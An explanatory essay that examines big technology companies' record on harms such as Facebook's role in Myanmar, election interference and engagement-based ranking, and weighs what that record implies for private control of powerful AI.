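# The record of big technology companies on public safety, welfare and democracy, and what it implies for private control of powerful AI

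## What is the record, and what argument rests on it?

A few technology companies run the services through which billions of people read the news, talk to relatives, shop, work and store their files. Over the past fifteen years or so, journalists, researchers, former employees, regulators and courts have compiled a long record of complaints about what those services do to their users and to people who never signed up. Some of the complaints are still accusations, some have ended in verdicts, and many have ended in settlements in which the company paid without admitting the claims. Several of the same companies now build the most capable artificial intelligence systems or pay others to build them, so people have started to use the record also as evidence about who should control AI.

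Seven companies account for most of the record. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Google owns YouTube and the dominant search engine. X was called Twitter until 2023, and TikTok is a short-video service. Facebook, YouTube, X and TikTok are large platforms, meaning online services that are each run by one company and have hundreds of millions of users. They make their money mainly from advertising. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft mostly sell goods and deliveries, phones, software and computing power, so the complaints against them are different.

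The harms fall roughly into public safety, welfare and democracy. Public safety covers violence, crime and security failures, such as Facebook's alleged role in spreading incitement against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. Welfare covers people's health, money and working conditions. It includes fraud against users, injuries in warehouses and the mental health of teenagers, over which Meta settled with a group of US state attorneys general in 2026. Democracy covers elections, public debate and influence on government. Many cases fit more than one category. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) describes the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data, as a privacy scandal, though most people remember it as an election story. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in penalties over the case, and Meta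 plans to appeal.

### How attention becomes money

Instagram is free to use, and Meta's income from each user depends on how long she stays, because Meta sells advertising slots between the posts. For example, a woman waiting for a bus opens Instagram and, after a few posts, sees an advertisement for running shoes. The shoe shop pays Meta for that slot because Meta's data suggest that she runs. Meta may sell three such slots if the bus comes in two minutes, or fifteen if the bus is late and she scrolls for ten.

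Meta (2026) reported $196.2 billion of advertising revenue for 2025, about 98% of its total revenue of $201.0 billion. Some 3.58 billion people used its apps on an average day that December, so it earned roughly $55 from advertising that year for each daily user. Meta showed 12% more advertisements than the year before and charged 9% more per advertisement on average, which together account for the 22% rise in its advertising revenue.

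She keeps scrolling largely because of the order of the posts. There are far more of them than she will read, so software sorts them. Early feeds mostly put the newest post on top. Engagement-based ranking instead orders posts by how likely the user is to click, watch, share or comment. Most large platforms now rank mainly this way, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Instagram and Twitter switched in 2016 and Reddit in 2021.

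In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement for each post, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). The newer code that X (2026) published predicts fifteen, and anyone can follow its steps. The system gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from strangers, and throws out duplicates and blocked authors. A model then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it, linger over it, block its author and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

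score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. After a few adjustments, such as stopping one author from filling the feed, the highest-scoring posts go to the top.

The weights strongly affect the ranking, but X left them out of its January 2026 release, VentureBeat reported. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, cited an analysis of Twitter's 2023 code by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist. He found that if a repost counts as 1, a like counts as 0.5 and a reply as 27. Suppose a system with those weights gives the baby picture a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a repost and a 0.2% chance of a reply. The picture scores 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.054 = 0.114. A post insulting the town's cyclists has only a 3% chance of a like and the same 1% chance of a repost, but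 a 2% chance of a reply, probably an angry one. It scores 0.015 + 0.01 + 0.54 = 0.565, about five times as much. A system designed to encourage replies can therefore promote insults even if no engineer wants it to.

Ranking posts by predicted engagement does hold people's attention. Cunningham and colleagues note that in 2020 Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed, and over the next three months those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. The ordinary feed in such tests also uses many other ranking terms, so the difference isn't due only to predicting engagement. Many people at the workshop had also found that posts with higher engagement tend to be lower in quality, especially posts about politics and health. "Quality" here means a score for the post itself, such as how informative or toxic it is, regardless of who sees it.

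The conflict is weaker over longer periods. Facebook once dropped some of the quality terms, including its penalty for clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, posts appeared on their screens about 0.4% more often, but after two years they were less active than other users. So a platform has a commercial reason to remove junk that eventually drives its users away, but much less reason to act on harm that doesn't make them use it less, or that falls on other people.

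### Why the bill can go to someone else

Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on people outside a transaction and so isn't included in the price. Factory smoke is the standard example. On a platform, the post about cyclists might falsely name a man as the rider who knocked down a child, and he might lose his job over it. He may never have had an account. The shoe shop gets its customer and the platform gets its fee, but the price of the advertisement doesn't include his loss. US law makes it hard for him to recover that loss from the platform, because Section 230, a 1996 law, shields online services from most liability for what their users post.

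Harm to the woman at the bus stop fits the idea of an externality less neatly. Unlike the cyclist, she is not a bystander, because she accepted the terms of service. But the advertiser and the platform agree the price between them without accounting for any sleep she loses to late-night scrolling, so whether that harm counts as an externality is partly a matter of definition. The idea fits other parts of the record badly. A warehouse worker with a bad back, for example, has a contract with her employer. Benefits can also go unpriced. A flood warning that spreads through a feed may save people who have never looked at an advertisement on it.

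### Five claims that people run together

"Look at what they did" can mean any of these:

1. Harm occurred.
2. The company's product contributed to it.
3. The company knew.
4. The company could have prevented it at reasonable cost.
5. Another controller would have done better.

An invented case shows the difference between how serious a harm is and how much an app contributed to it. In a town where everyone uses an app called Corner, a crowd beats up a pharmacist after a rumour that he poisons children. If the rumour spread by telephone and through the market, and the only post about it on Corner had forty views, most of them after the beating, then the harm was terrible but the app had almost nothing to do with it.

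Change the facts. Corner's ranking put the rumour at the top of 60,000 feeds, and the attackers arranged to meet in the comments. Now the product contributed. But the posts were in a language that nobody on the staff could read, no user had reported them, and nothing similar had happened before, so the company did not know. (It may well have been careless not to hire someone who could read the language. Still, "should have known" is a different accusation from "knew".)

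In the next version of the case, an employee spots the rumour a day early and writes a memo about it, so the company knows. But the river is in flood that week, and thousands of people are using Corner to find rescue boats. The engineers can stop the rumour only by shutting off posting across the whole region. They could prevent the beating that way, but few people would call it reasonable to do so during the flood.

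Now suppose the engineers had a less disruptive option, a limit on re-sharing posts from strangers. In their tests, it reduced the time people spent in the app by 1%, and the managers rejected it. The managers would then deserve most of the criticism they get, but the pharmacist might not have been safer with someone else in charge. The likeliest buyer for Corner was a rival with the same ranking system and fewer staff. The other candidate was the regional government, whose governor had been repeating the rumour on the radio. To show that another controller would have done better, a critic has to point to one, such as a cooperative in the next valley that ran a similar app, applied the limit and saw the rumour die out.

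Each claim needs different evidence. Hospital and police records can establish that harm occurred. To show that a product contributed, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. Internal documents can show what managers knew. Judging whether a company could reasonably have prevented the harm requires test results and a view about what counts as reasonable. The best evidence for comparing controllers would be the same service under different owners, but such cases are rare.

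The remedies also differ. If a product contributes to harm, there is a case for changing the product, whoever owns it. If the managers knew about the harm and had a cheap fix they didn't use, that strengthens the case for fines, liability and binding rules, and for doubting the company's word next time. All of these remedies could leave the owners in place. Only the claim that another controller would have done better directly favours changing who is in control.

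### The argument from the record to AI

Defenders of the industry also appeal to its history. In *How Big Tech Is Ruining the Dream of AI*, a 2023 essay in The New Republic, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, declined to promise ordinary people anything very specific from AI. He said instead, "People can look at our track record." The essay calls that record "a troubled one at best" and includes social media and the gig economy among its examples.

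Chesterman (2025), a law professor, argues in *Silicon Sovereigns* that the most important divide over AI may be between public and private rather than between East and West, because the technology is moving economic and increasingly political power away from governments. By 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked. Chesterman connects this with incentives to "move fast and break things", an early Facebook motto that Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, repeated to investors in 2012.

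Two terms need fixing before the argument can go into steps. Private control is an arrangement in which a company's owners and managers decide how an AI system is built, released and used, within the law. Powerful AI means frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the stronger systems that may follow. The argument then runs:

1. The products and practices of large technology companies have contributed to serious harm to public safety, welfare and democracy.
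2. In important cases the companies knew about the harm, could have reduced it at reasonable cost, and did not.
3. They failed to act because of lasting features of their position: owners gained from growth, other people bore much of the cost, and outside checks were weak or late.
4. The companies that control powerful AI are the same ones, or share those features.
5. Powerful AI could do at least as much harm, and some of it might be impossible to undo.
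6. So, under private control, powerful AI will probably lead to serious harm that its controllers could have prevented.
7. Some other arrangement would do better, counting the benefits it might lose as well as the harms it might avoid.
8. So private companies should not control powerful AI.

The argument relies on the explanation in premise 3 to draw conclusions about the future from the past. That explanation makes the record evidence about a type of organization, and the question is then whether AI developers belong to that type. Without it, the record shows only what particular managers did with particular products, such as news feeds, which differ from chatbots. Premise 7 repeats the claim about another controller, this time for future cases.

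The seventh step is also where people who accept the first six disagree. They might want strict rules for private owners, a government-funded service alongside the private ones, or nationalization. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and a severe critic of the industry, told The New Republic that the public can benefit from a technology either by owning it or by steering it towards high wages and employment, and that state ownership of the whole AI sector was not his first choice.

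### The same companies, in several roles

Premise 4 can partly be checked by looking up who owns what. Google builds the Gemini models. Meta followed later with Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model" in the company's third-quarter results (Meta, 2026). Elon Musk, who owns X, also founded xAI, the company that makes Grok. PPC Land reported that the model that ranks X's feed derives from Grok-1.

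Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models, but their larger role so far has been to finance other companies' models. By the end of June 2026, Microsoft had paid in $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had committed to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT (陆, 2026, *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*). It has also invested in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. OpenAI in turn brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September, about 11% of the company's total and more than it made from Xbox (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). Amazon has put $50 billion into OpenAI for a stake of roughly 5%, according to a Financial Times figure cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

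Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing in November 2026 put Amazon's share of the company at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%. Amazon could raise its share to 23.8% by converting the rest of its loan notes, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Both companies also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell AI that competes with it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*).

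Owning a stake in an AI company does not necessarily give an investor control of it. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (2026), the technology columnist M.G. Siegler complains that hardly anyone discusses these holdings, but he grants that none is a controlling one and reads them as hedges on the investors' own AI work. *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the big investors' shares in Anthropic generally carry no votes, and that a company called Founder LLC was to hold 50.1% of the voting power. Amazon and Google therefore supply Anthropic, profit from it and compete with it, but other people hold the votes. At Google and Meta, by contrast, the managers who answer for the platforms also decide what happens to the companies' own AI.

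## Did platforms contribute to mass violence?

The gravest accusation against any of the seven companies is that Facebook helped cause the killing and expulsion of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in western Myanmar. Their persecution is much older than Facebook. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar* (2018) describes expulsions in the 1970s and 1990s, and official limits on where Rohingya could travel and how many children they could have. Most had no citizenship anywhere. Without Facebook, Myanmar would still have had the same army, the same prejudices and some other way of spreading rumours.

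### One app for a whole country

Myanmar went from about one mobile subscription per hundred people in 2010 to almost 96 in 2016, and Facebook spread with the phones. According to the UN mission's detailed findings, shopkeepers offered to set up accounts for customers who were new to the internet, and phone companies sold cheap data that worked only on Facebook. For just over a year, until September 2017, people could also use a basic version without paying for data. By 2018 Facebook had roughly 20 million active users in the country. Ministries, newspapers and the commander of the army published there, which made Facebook look like a reliable source even when it carried rumours.

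Posts about the alleged rape and murder of a Buddhist woman circulated widely before violence broke out in 2012 in Myanmar's Rakhine State, where most Rohingya lived. Posts about another alleged rape preceded riots in Mandalay in 2014. A 2018 Reuters investigation by Steve Stecklow described researchers and activists who had warned Facebook about the problem from 2013 onwards. One of them, the entrepreneur David Madden, told staff at its headquarters in 2015 that the platform could play the part radio had played in Rwanda's genocide. Stecklow reported that in early 2015 only two of the people who reviewed posts for Facebook could speak Burmese.

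A Facebook post called a human rights worker a "national traitor" for supposedly cooperating with the UN investigators. Users shared it more than a thousand times, and some commenters called for his death. The investigators reported the post four times, and each time Facebook replied that it broke no specific rule. The post came down several weeks later, after the investigators went through a personal contact at the company. Months afterwards, they found at least 16 copies still online.

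In September 2017, during the violence in Rakhine, two chain messages spread on Facebook Messenger. One told Buddhists that Muslims were preparing an attack for 11 September, and the other told Muslims the same about Buddhists. Local civil society groups linked the messages to at least three violent incidents. The connection between platform and violence is fairly direct here, but the messages spread through a private messaging service, where no ranking system decides what people see.

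### August 2017

On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group called ARSA attacked a military base and up to 30 security posts, killing 12 security personnel. Within hours Myanmar's army began what it called "clearance operations" across hundreds of villages. Soldiers, often with police and sometimes with local men, shot villagers, raped women and girls on a massive scale and burned houses with people inside. Together they destroyed all or part of at least 392 villages. The UN fact-finding mission considered up to 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate. Nearly 725,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh by mid-August 2018.

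The mission named the army as the main perpetrator and found signs of planning. Commanders had flown in two light infantry divisions earlier in August, and the authorities had armed local Rakhine men. At the height of the operations, the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, wrote that the "Bengali problem" was an "unfinished job". The mission judged the evidence sufficient to investigate and prosecute senior officers for genocide.

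The case against Facebook is weaker for violence by an infantry division, which moves on orders, than for violence by a crowd that might not have gathered without a rumour. Facebook could still have contributed less directly, for instance by making neighbours willing to join in or by making the operations popular with the Buddhist majority. The commander used Facebook to post his remark about the unfinished job.

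### What the investigators concluded

In March 2018 the mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, spoke of the "determining role" of social media, as Time reported. People still quote the phrase as the UN's verdict, but the mission's written findings that August and September were more careful. The mission had "no doubt" that hate speech in Myanmar, on Facebook and elsewhere, had significantly raised tension and helped create a climate in which people may be more open to calls for violence. It wrote in the UN report that the extent to which Facebook posts had led to actual discrimination and violence "must be independently and thoroughly examined". The investigators had interviewed 875 victims and witnesses, whose accounts were better evidence of who burned a village than of whether the attackers would have acted differently with a different news feed. Data on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar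 would have helped, but Facebook told the mission it couldn't provide figures by country.

Facebook paid BSR, a non-profit consultancy on responsible business, to assess the company's human rights impact in Myanmar, though BSR kept editorial control. BSR's staff visited the country twice and consulted about 60 people there. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) attributes the incitement to a minority of users and stresses weak law and low digital literacy. BSR stated that the assessment was neither an audit nor a fact-finding mission. A critic on the international law blog Opinio Juris complained in *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) that it "neatly sidesteps difficult questions" the UN had raised.

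Writing for Facebook in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) summarised BSR's conclusion that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people using its platform to "foment division and incite offline violence". He added that Facebook agreed it could and should do more. The company had already conceded that it had been "too slow" to react.

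Facebook made repairs quickly once it decided to. By November 2018 it had 99 reviewers who were native speakers of Myanmar's languages, or about one for every 200,000 users. In August it had banned 20 people and organizations, including Min Aung Hlaing, and taken down accounts and pages with almost 12 million followers in total. Warofka also reported that Facebook itself now found 63% of the hate speech it acted on, up from 13% a year earlier. That percentage excludes hate speech that nobody caught, so it doesn't show how much Facebook missed. About a decade after the early campaigns, Human Rights Myanmar assessed 232 Facebook posts against international standards for its report *a year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar*. The group concluded that hate speech serious enough for the law to restrict persisted on the platform.

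The UN and BSR mostly faulted Facebook for failing to remove harmful content. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) argued that Facebook's ranking and recommendation systems had actively spread hatred of the Rohingya because it held users' attention, and that the company had therefore contributed to the harm and owed the victims a remedy. The report relied on interviews with Rohingya refugees and on internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee. In one document from August 2019, an employee wrote that there was compelling evidence that virality, recommendations and optimizing for engagement were a significant part of why such speech flourished.

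The mechanism is plausible, since engagement-based ranking rewards posts that draw angry replies. But the document describes Facebook worldwide, two years after the violence. Amnesty had no record of what people in Rakhine saw in their feeds in 2017, and no comparison with what a chronological feed would have shown them. Facebook's moderation failures in Myanmar are much better documented than amplification by its ranking system.

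### The case in the American courts

Rohingya refugees sued Meta in California for at least $150 billion, arguing that Facebook was a defective product. Their theory was close to Amnesty's, but they also argued that people who got likes and comments on hateful posts learned to write more of them.

A district court dismissed the case because the refugees had sued too late. On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the dismissal for a different reason, Section 230, the law that shields services from liability for users' posts. Nelson and Berzon (2026), in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, set out the reasoning and their own doubts about it. The court's test has three parts:

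1. The defendant must run an interactive computer service. Both sides agreed that Meta does.
2. The claim must treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker. Under the circuit's earlier decisions, matching users with posts is publishing, even if the users never asked for them. The judges contrasted a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. There the alleged danger was speeding, which didn't depend on anything another user had posted. (Lawyers in the later cases about teenagers have relied on a similar distinction.)
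3. Someone else must have provided the content. Meta would lose its protection if it had materially contributed to what made the posts unlawful. The judges found that it had not, because the ranking system promoted whatever drew engagement and gave anti-Rohingya posts no special treatment.

So the system's indifference to what it promoted, which for the plaintiffs was the defect, counted in Meta's favour.

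The refugees may have had a better argument in their allegation that people could post in Burmese but could report posts only through an English interface. In 2025 the same court had let a claim about a faulty reporting system proceed against Twitter despite Section 230. But the refugees' lawyers mentioned the argument only once in their opening brief and left it out of their reply, so the judges treated it as forfeited.

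The immunity ruling did not decide whether Facebook contributed to the violence in Myanmar. At this stage of a case, judges assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and ask whether the plaintiffs could then win under the law. Nobody testified about Myanmar, and no court weighed the evidence.

All three judges also thought that their circuit reads Section 230 too broadly. Berzon, joined by Fletcher, wrote that she would have let the claims past Section 230 if the circuit's precedents had not bound her, and she urged a larger panel to reconsider those precedents. Nelson also wanted the court to revisit the issue, but in a case about a modern, personalized algorithm rather than one from 2009. He expected the refugees to lose even without Section 230, because he doubted that Facebook is legally a "product". The law professor Eric Goldman was less troubled by the outcome and, in *Ninth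 Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* (2026), called the facts a "straightforward Section 230 situation" despite the tragedy.

The refugees asked for a rehearing in May, according to MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*. Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reports that Meta opposed the request in June, arguing that the court did not need to reconsider its reading of the law.

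### The Ethiopian case in Kenya

Section 230 does not bind courts outside the United States. In November 2021, during Ethiopia's civil war, gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, outside his home after Facebook posts had made accusations against him by name. His son Abrham says that he reported the posts and that Facebook did not take them down in time. In December 2022, Abrham sued Meta in Kenya, where Facebook's moderators for the region had worked from Nairobi. He was joined by Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian researcher at Amnesty International, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organization. They want a compensation fund of well over a billion dollars, more moderators and changes to Facebook's ranking system.

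Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it. The High Court in Nairobi rejected that argument in April 2025 and allowed the case to proceed, but made no finding on whether Facebook contributed to the killing. The case is a simpler test of causation than Myanmar because it involves one victim, a few posts that identified him and a record of when people reported them.

### What natural experiments add

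Comparing violence in places with heavy and light Facebook use proves little about Facebook's effect, because these places differ in other ways too. Young men, for example, use social media and commit a large share of violent crime, so places with more of them may have more of both. The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz avoided much of this problem in *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), a study of attacks on refugees in Germany in 2015 and 2016.

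They measured two things. One was how many people in each town used the Facebook page of the AfD, a far-right party, relative to its population. The other was how many posts about refugees appeared on that page each week across the country. Simplified, their model was:

attacks in town *i* in week *t* = β × (AfD page users per head in *i* × refugee posts in *t*) + town effect + week effect

The town effect accounts for anything lasting about a town, such as its age structure or old hostility to foreigners. The week effect accounts for whatever happened across Germany that week, such as a terrorist attack. β then measures how much more attacks rose in the heavily exposed towns than in the others when the page had many posts about refugees. Attacks did rise more in the heavily exposed towns, and posts on other subjects showed no such pattern.

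Müller and Schwarz used internet outages to test whether Facebook contributed to the attacks or only reflected local anger. A frightening week might stir up far-right towns more than others even without Facebook, but in that case an outage should not affect the number of attacks. When the local internet failed, the extra attacks in exposed towns disappeared. Disruptions to Facebook itself also weakened the link between posts and attacks. Müller and Schwarz roughly estimate that the posts accounted for a minority of the attacks.

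The study's local outages can't isolate Facebook's effect because they also cut off messaging apps and news sites, and there were few disruptions to Facebook itself. The study estimated exposure from users who made their home town public. It measured the effect of hateful posts reaching people rather than the effect of ranking, and a chronological feed might have carried many of the same posts.

Research on Russia suggests that such effects are most likely where hostility already exists. In *Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied VKontakte, the country's main social network. Its founder had first invited fellow students in St Petersburg, so the network took hold early in their home towns, for reasons that had little to do with local hatred. Wider use led to more ethnic hate crime, but only in cities where nationalist feeling was already strong. The effect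 was larger for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that the network helped people find one another.

Evidence from poorer countries is thinner. The most relevant study for Myanmar may be David Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), which examined radio in Rwanda. In 1994 a station called RTLM urged Hutus to kill Tutsis, and hills blocked its signal in some villages but not in others nearby. Yanagizawa-Drott compared these villages and estimated that the broadcasts caused about a tenth of participation in the genocide. RTLM's own staff called for killing, which Facebook's did not, so the estimate can't be applied directly to Facebook. The study does show that mass media can add measurably to a genocide that a state is already organizing.

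Cutting internet access may not reduce violence. Jan Rydzak's *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019) found that in India, where authorities often cut the internet during unrest, violent protest tended to rise after shutdowns. One possible reason is that peaceful protest takes more coordination than a riot does. But officials may also order shutdowns where they already expect violence, so the pattern is at best suggestive evidence that shutdowns increase it.

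### The five claims in Myanmar

No one seriously disputes that harm occurred. Facebook's contribution to a climate of hatred is also well supported, both by the UN's findings and by a mechanism that researchers have observed in Germany and Russia. But the violence in those two countries was more like Myanmar's mob violence than its army operations. Facebook therefore probably contributed to riots and to threats against individuals, but it is unknown what share of the August 2017 killings would not have happened without it, and that share could be small.

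There is strong evidence that Facebook knew users were spreading hatred in Myanmar. People who knew the country had told the company so for years, and had also told it that hardly anyone working for it could read the posts. But nothing in the record suggests that Facebook knew of the army's plans.

Facebook could have hired the reviewers sooner. It took in about $40 billion in 2017, so cost is a poor excuse, and it found 99 of them within about a year once it tried. Reviewers hired earlier would probably have removed a good deal of incitement and might have protected people like the man the UN mission tried to help, but it is hard to believe they would have stopped the infantry.

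The Myanmar case offers almost no support for putting platforms under the control of the country's own government. Officials denied the atrocities on their own Facebook pages. When the government funded a team to monitor social media in 2018, local civil society groups feared that it would bring surveillance and censorship. A private owner with more Burmese-speaking staff would have been an improvement, and so would an outside regulator able to demand such staff, but neither was available in 2017.

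## Did platforms distort elections or make politics more hostile?

Nobody recorded what people in Rakhine saw on Facebook in 2017. Researchers have much better data on American elections, including from experiments in which they randomly changed people's feeds and then asked them about politics. "Distorting an election" can mean several things, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others. Outsiders, such as a foreign government, can use a platform to reach voters under false names. Ranking can change what citizens see even if nobody intends a political result. Or the company can use its own product to influence turnout or opinion.

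### Russia's campaign in 2016

Before the 2016 US presidential election the Internet Research Agency, an organization closely linked to the Russian government, ran accounts that posed as Americans. US investigators and researchers broadly agree that it wanted to help Donald Trump and to deepen divisions. Facebook later estimated that 126 million users could have seen the material over two years. (Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data is a separate affair.)

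That figure counts people who had a chance to see a post. To look for effects, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) repeatedly surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users during the election campaign and collected the posts in their timelines (*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*). In the last month, the average timeline contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, against 35 from politicians and 106 from national news organizations. That average overstates what most users saw, because 1% of them accounted for 70% of the exposure. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many of the Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so the posts mostly reached people who were likely to vote for Trump anyway.

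Exposure had no meaningful link to changes in people's views on eight issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in how they voted. The central estimate was a loss of 0.18 percentage points in Trump's vote among these users, with a 90% range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. The largest gain in that range is close to Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, but Hillary Clinton would have needed other close states as well. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so even a 0.78-point gain among these users would have moved the national vote much less.

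Eady and colleagues couldn't randomly assign who saw the posts, so they don't call these estimates causal. They also studied only Twitter, so their results don't measure the effect of the Democratic emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked that year, which reached voters largely through the news. Still, there is strong evidence that the fake accounts were a security failure, but very weak evidence that they changed the election result.

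The reaction to a foreign campaign may also do damage, for example if people stop trusting the vote count. Romania's reaction in 2024 went much further than America's.

### Romania's annulled vote

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had campaigned heavily on TikTok, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election. On 4 December the president declassified intelligence documents that described undeclared payments to influencers and a coordinated network of accounts promoting Georgescu. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote two days later, just before the run-off. The Rio Times' *Why Romania's Court Cancelled a Presidential Election* (2026) covers the court's reasons and its critics' objections.

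The documents compared the campaign with Russian operations elsewhere, but they did not show who had directed and paid for all of it. Some of the money may have come from within Romania. That December, the investigative outlet Snoop reported that the National Liberals, a mainstream party, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu.

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok the same month under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. Almost two years later, the Commission was still asking TikTok for evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). If it finds a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. TikTok has reported that in 2024 it removed six covert influence networks aimed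 at Romanians. Nobody has publicly established how many votes these networks changed, or whether TikTok should have caught them sooner.

Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs a European Parliament committee on protecting democracy, urged the Commission to publish its findings on the platforms. The delay helps those who think the court stole the election. In November AUR, a nationalist party whose leader lost the rerun, published a report of more than 400 pages accusing the court, the intelligence services and the Commission. The report's title, given in Rachieru's *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024* (2026), refers to the annulled votes of 9.4 million citizens. AUR has an obvious interest in the matter, but a public body did cancel the votes,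 whatever TikTok's role, and the party's complaint is hard to answer while much of the evidence remains secret.

### Changing the feed in 2020

Foreign accounts supply a tiny part of what people see, while ranking affects nearly all of it, so ranking could have larger effects. Meta and university researchers jointly ran the biggest tests on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in a project that Meta funded. The academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Three of the experiments changed users' feeds from 24 September to 23 December.

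In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned a chronological feed to some of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. The team had expected this to reduce polarization, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Users given the chronological feed spent less time on the apps and, on Facebook, saw less uncivil content, but on both apps they saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. The experiment detected no change in how far apart people's views on issues were, or in affective polarization, which is how much people dislike the other party compared with their own.

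In a second experiment, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), the team removed all reshared posts from the Facebook feeds of some users in a sample of about 23,000. These users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They also knew less about current events afterwards, but their political attitudes stayed much the same.

The third tested the "echo chamber" idea that people grow more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) found that the median American user got 50.4% of their content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups and 14.7% from the other side. Most of the content wasn't about politics. In an experiment with 23,377 participants, the researchers reduced the like-minded share to 36.2% in the treatment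 group, compared with 53.7% in the control group. This had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes.

Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The result excludes the more dramatic claims about echo chambers but not small effects, which can matter in a close election.

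### Was Facebook's feed normal that autumn?

Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that the chronological-feed study had not accounted for these changes. Because they affected only the ranked feed, the study might have made ordinary ranking look better at limiting misinformation than it was.

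Facebook's emergency ranking cut views of misinformation by at least 24% before the company dropped it in March 2021, according to University College Dublin, where the objection's senior author works. The study overlapped substantially with the period when the ranking was in use. The ranking was one of 63 "break glass" changes, and the public does not know exactly when most of them began or what they did, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*.

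Guess and colleagues stood by their results. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for that autumn, since both groups lived through the same election. But it is misleading for anyone, including Meta, to cite the result as a general finding about Facebook's ranking. The objection applies less to the other two experiments because both groups in each had ranked feeds, though the emergency measures may have reduced the amount of harmful material left for the researchers to remove.

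The episode also bears on whether Facebook could have prevented harm, because the company had a way to reduce misinformation substantially and gave it up after a few months. Whether keeping the changes would have been reasonable depends on their side effects, such as how much accurate news they also suppressed, and little information about those is public.

### Leaving altogether

In a deactivation study, researchers pay randomly chosen users to leave a platform temporarily and compare them with users who stay. For *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid 27% to leave for the six weeks before election day and the rest for only one week.

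Those who left for six weeks took less part in politics, mainly because they did less of it online. Affective polarization, turnout and belief that the election was legitimate barely changed. Leaving Facebook may have reduced votes for Trump, but the result did not meet the team's preset threshold for statistical significance. An experiment in 2018 had found that a month off Facebook reduced political polarization. The results may differ because the 2018 experiment took place around a midterm, while the later one took place during a presidential election that people could hardly avoid hearing about.

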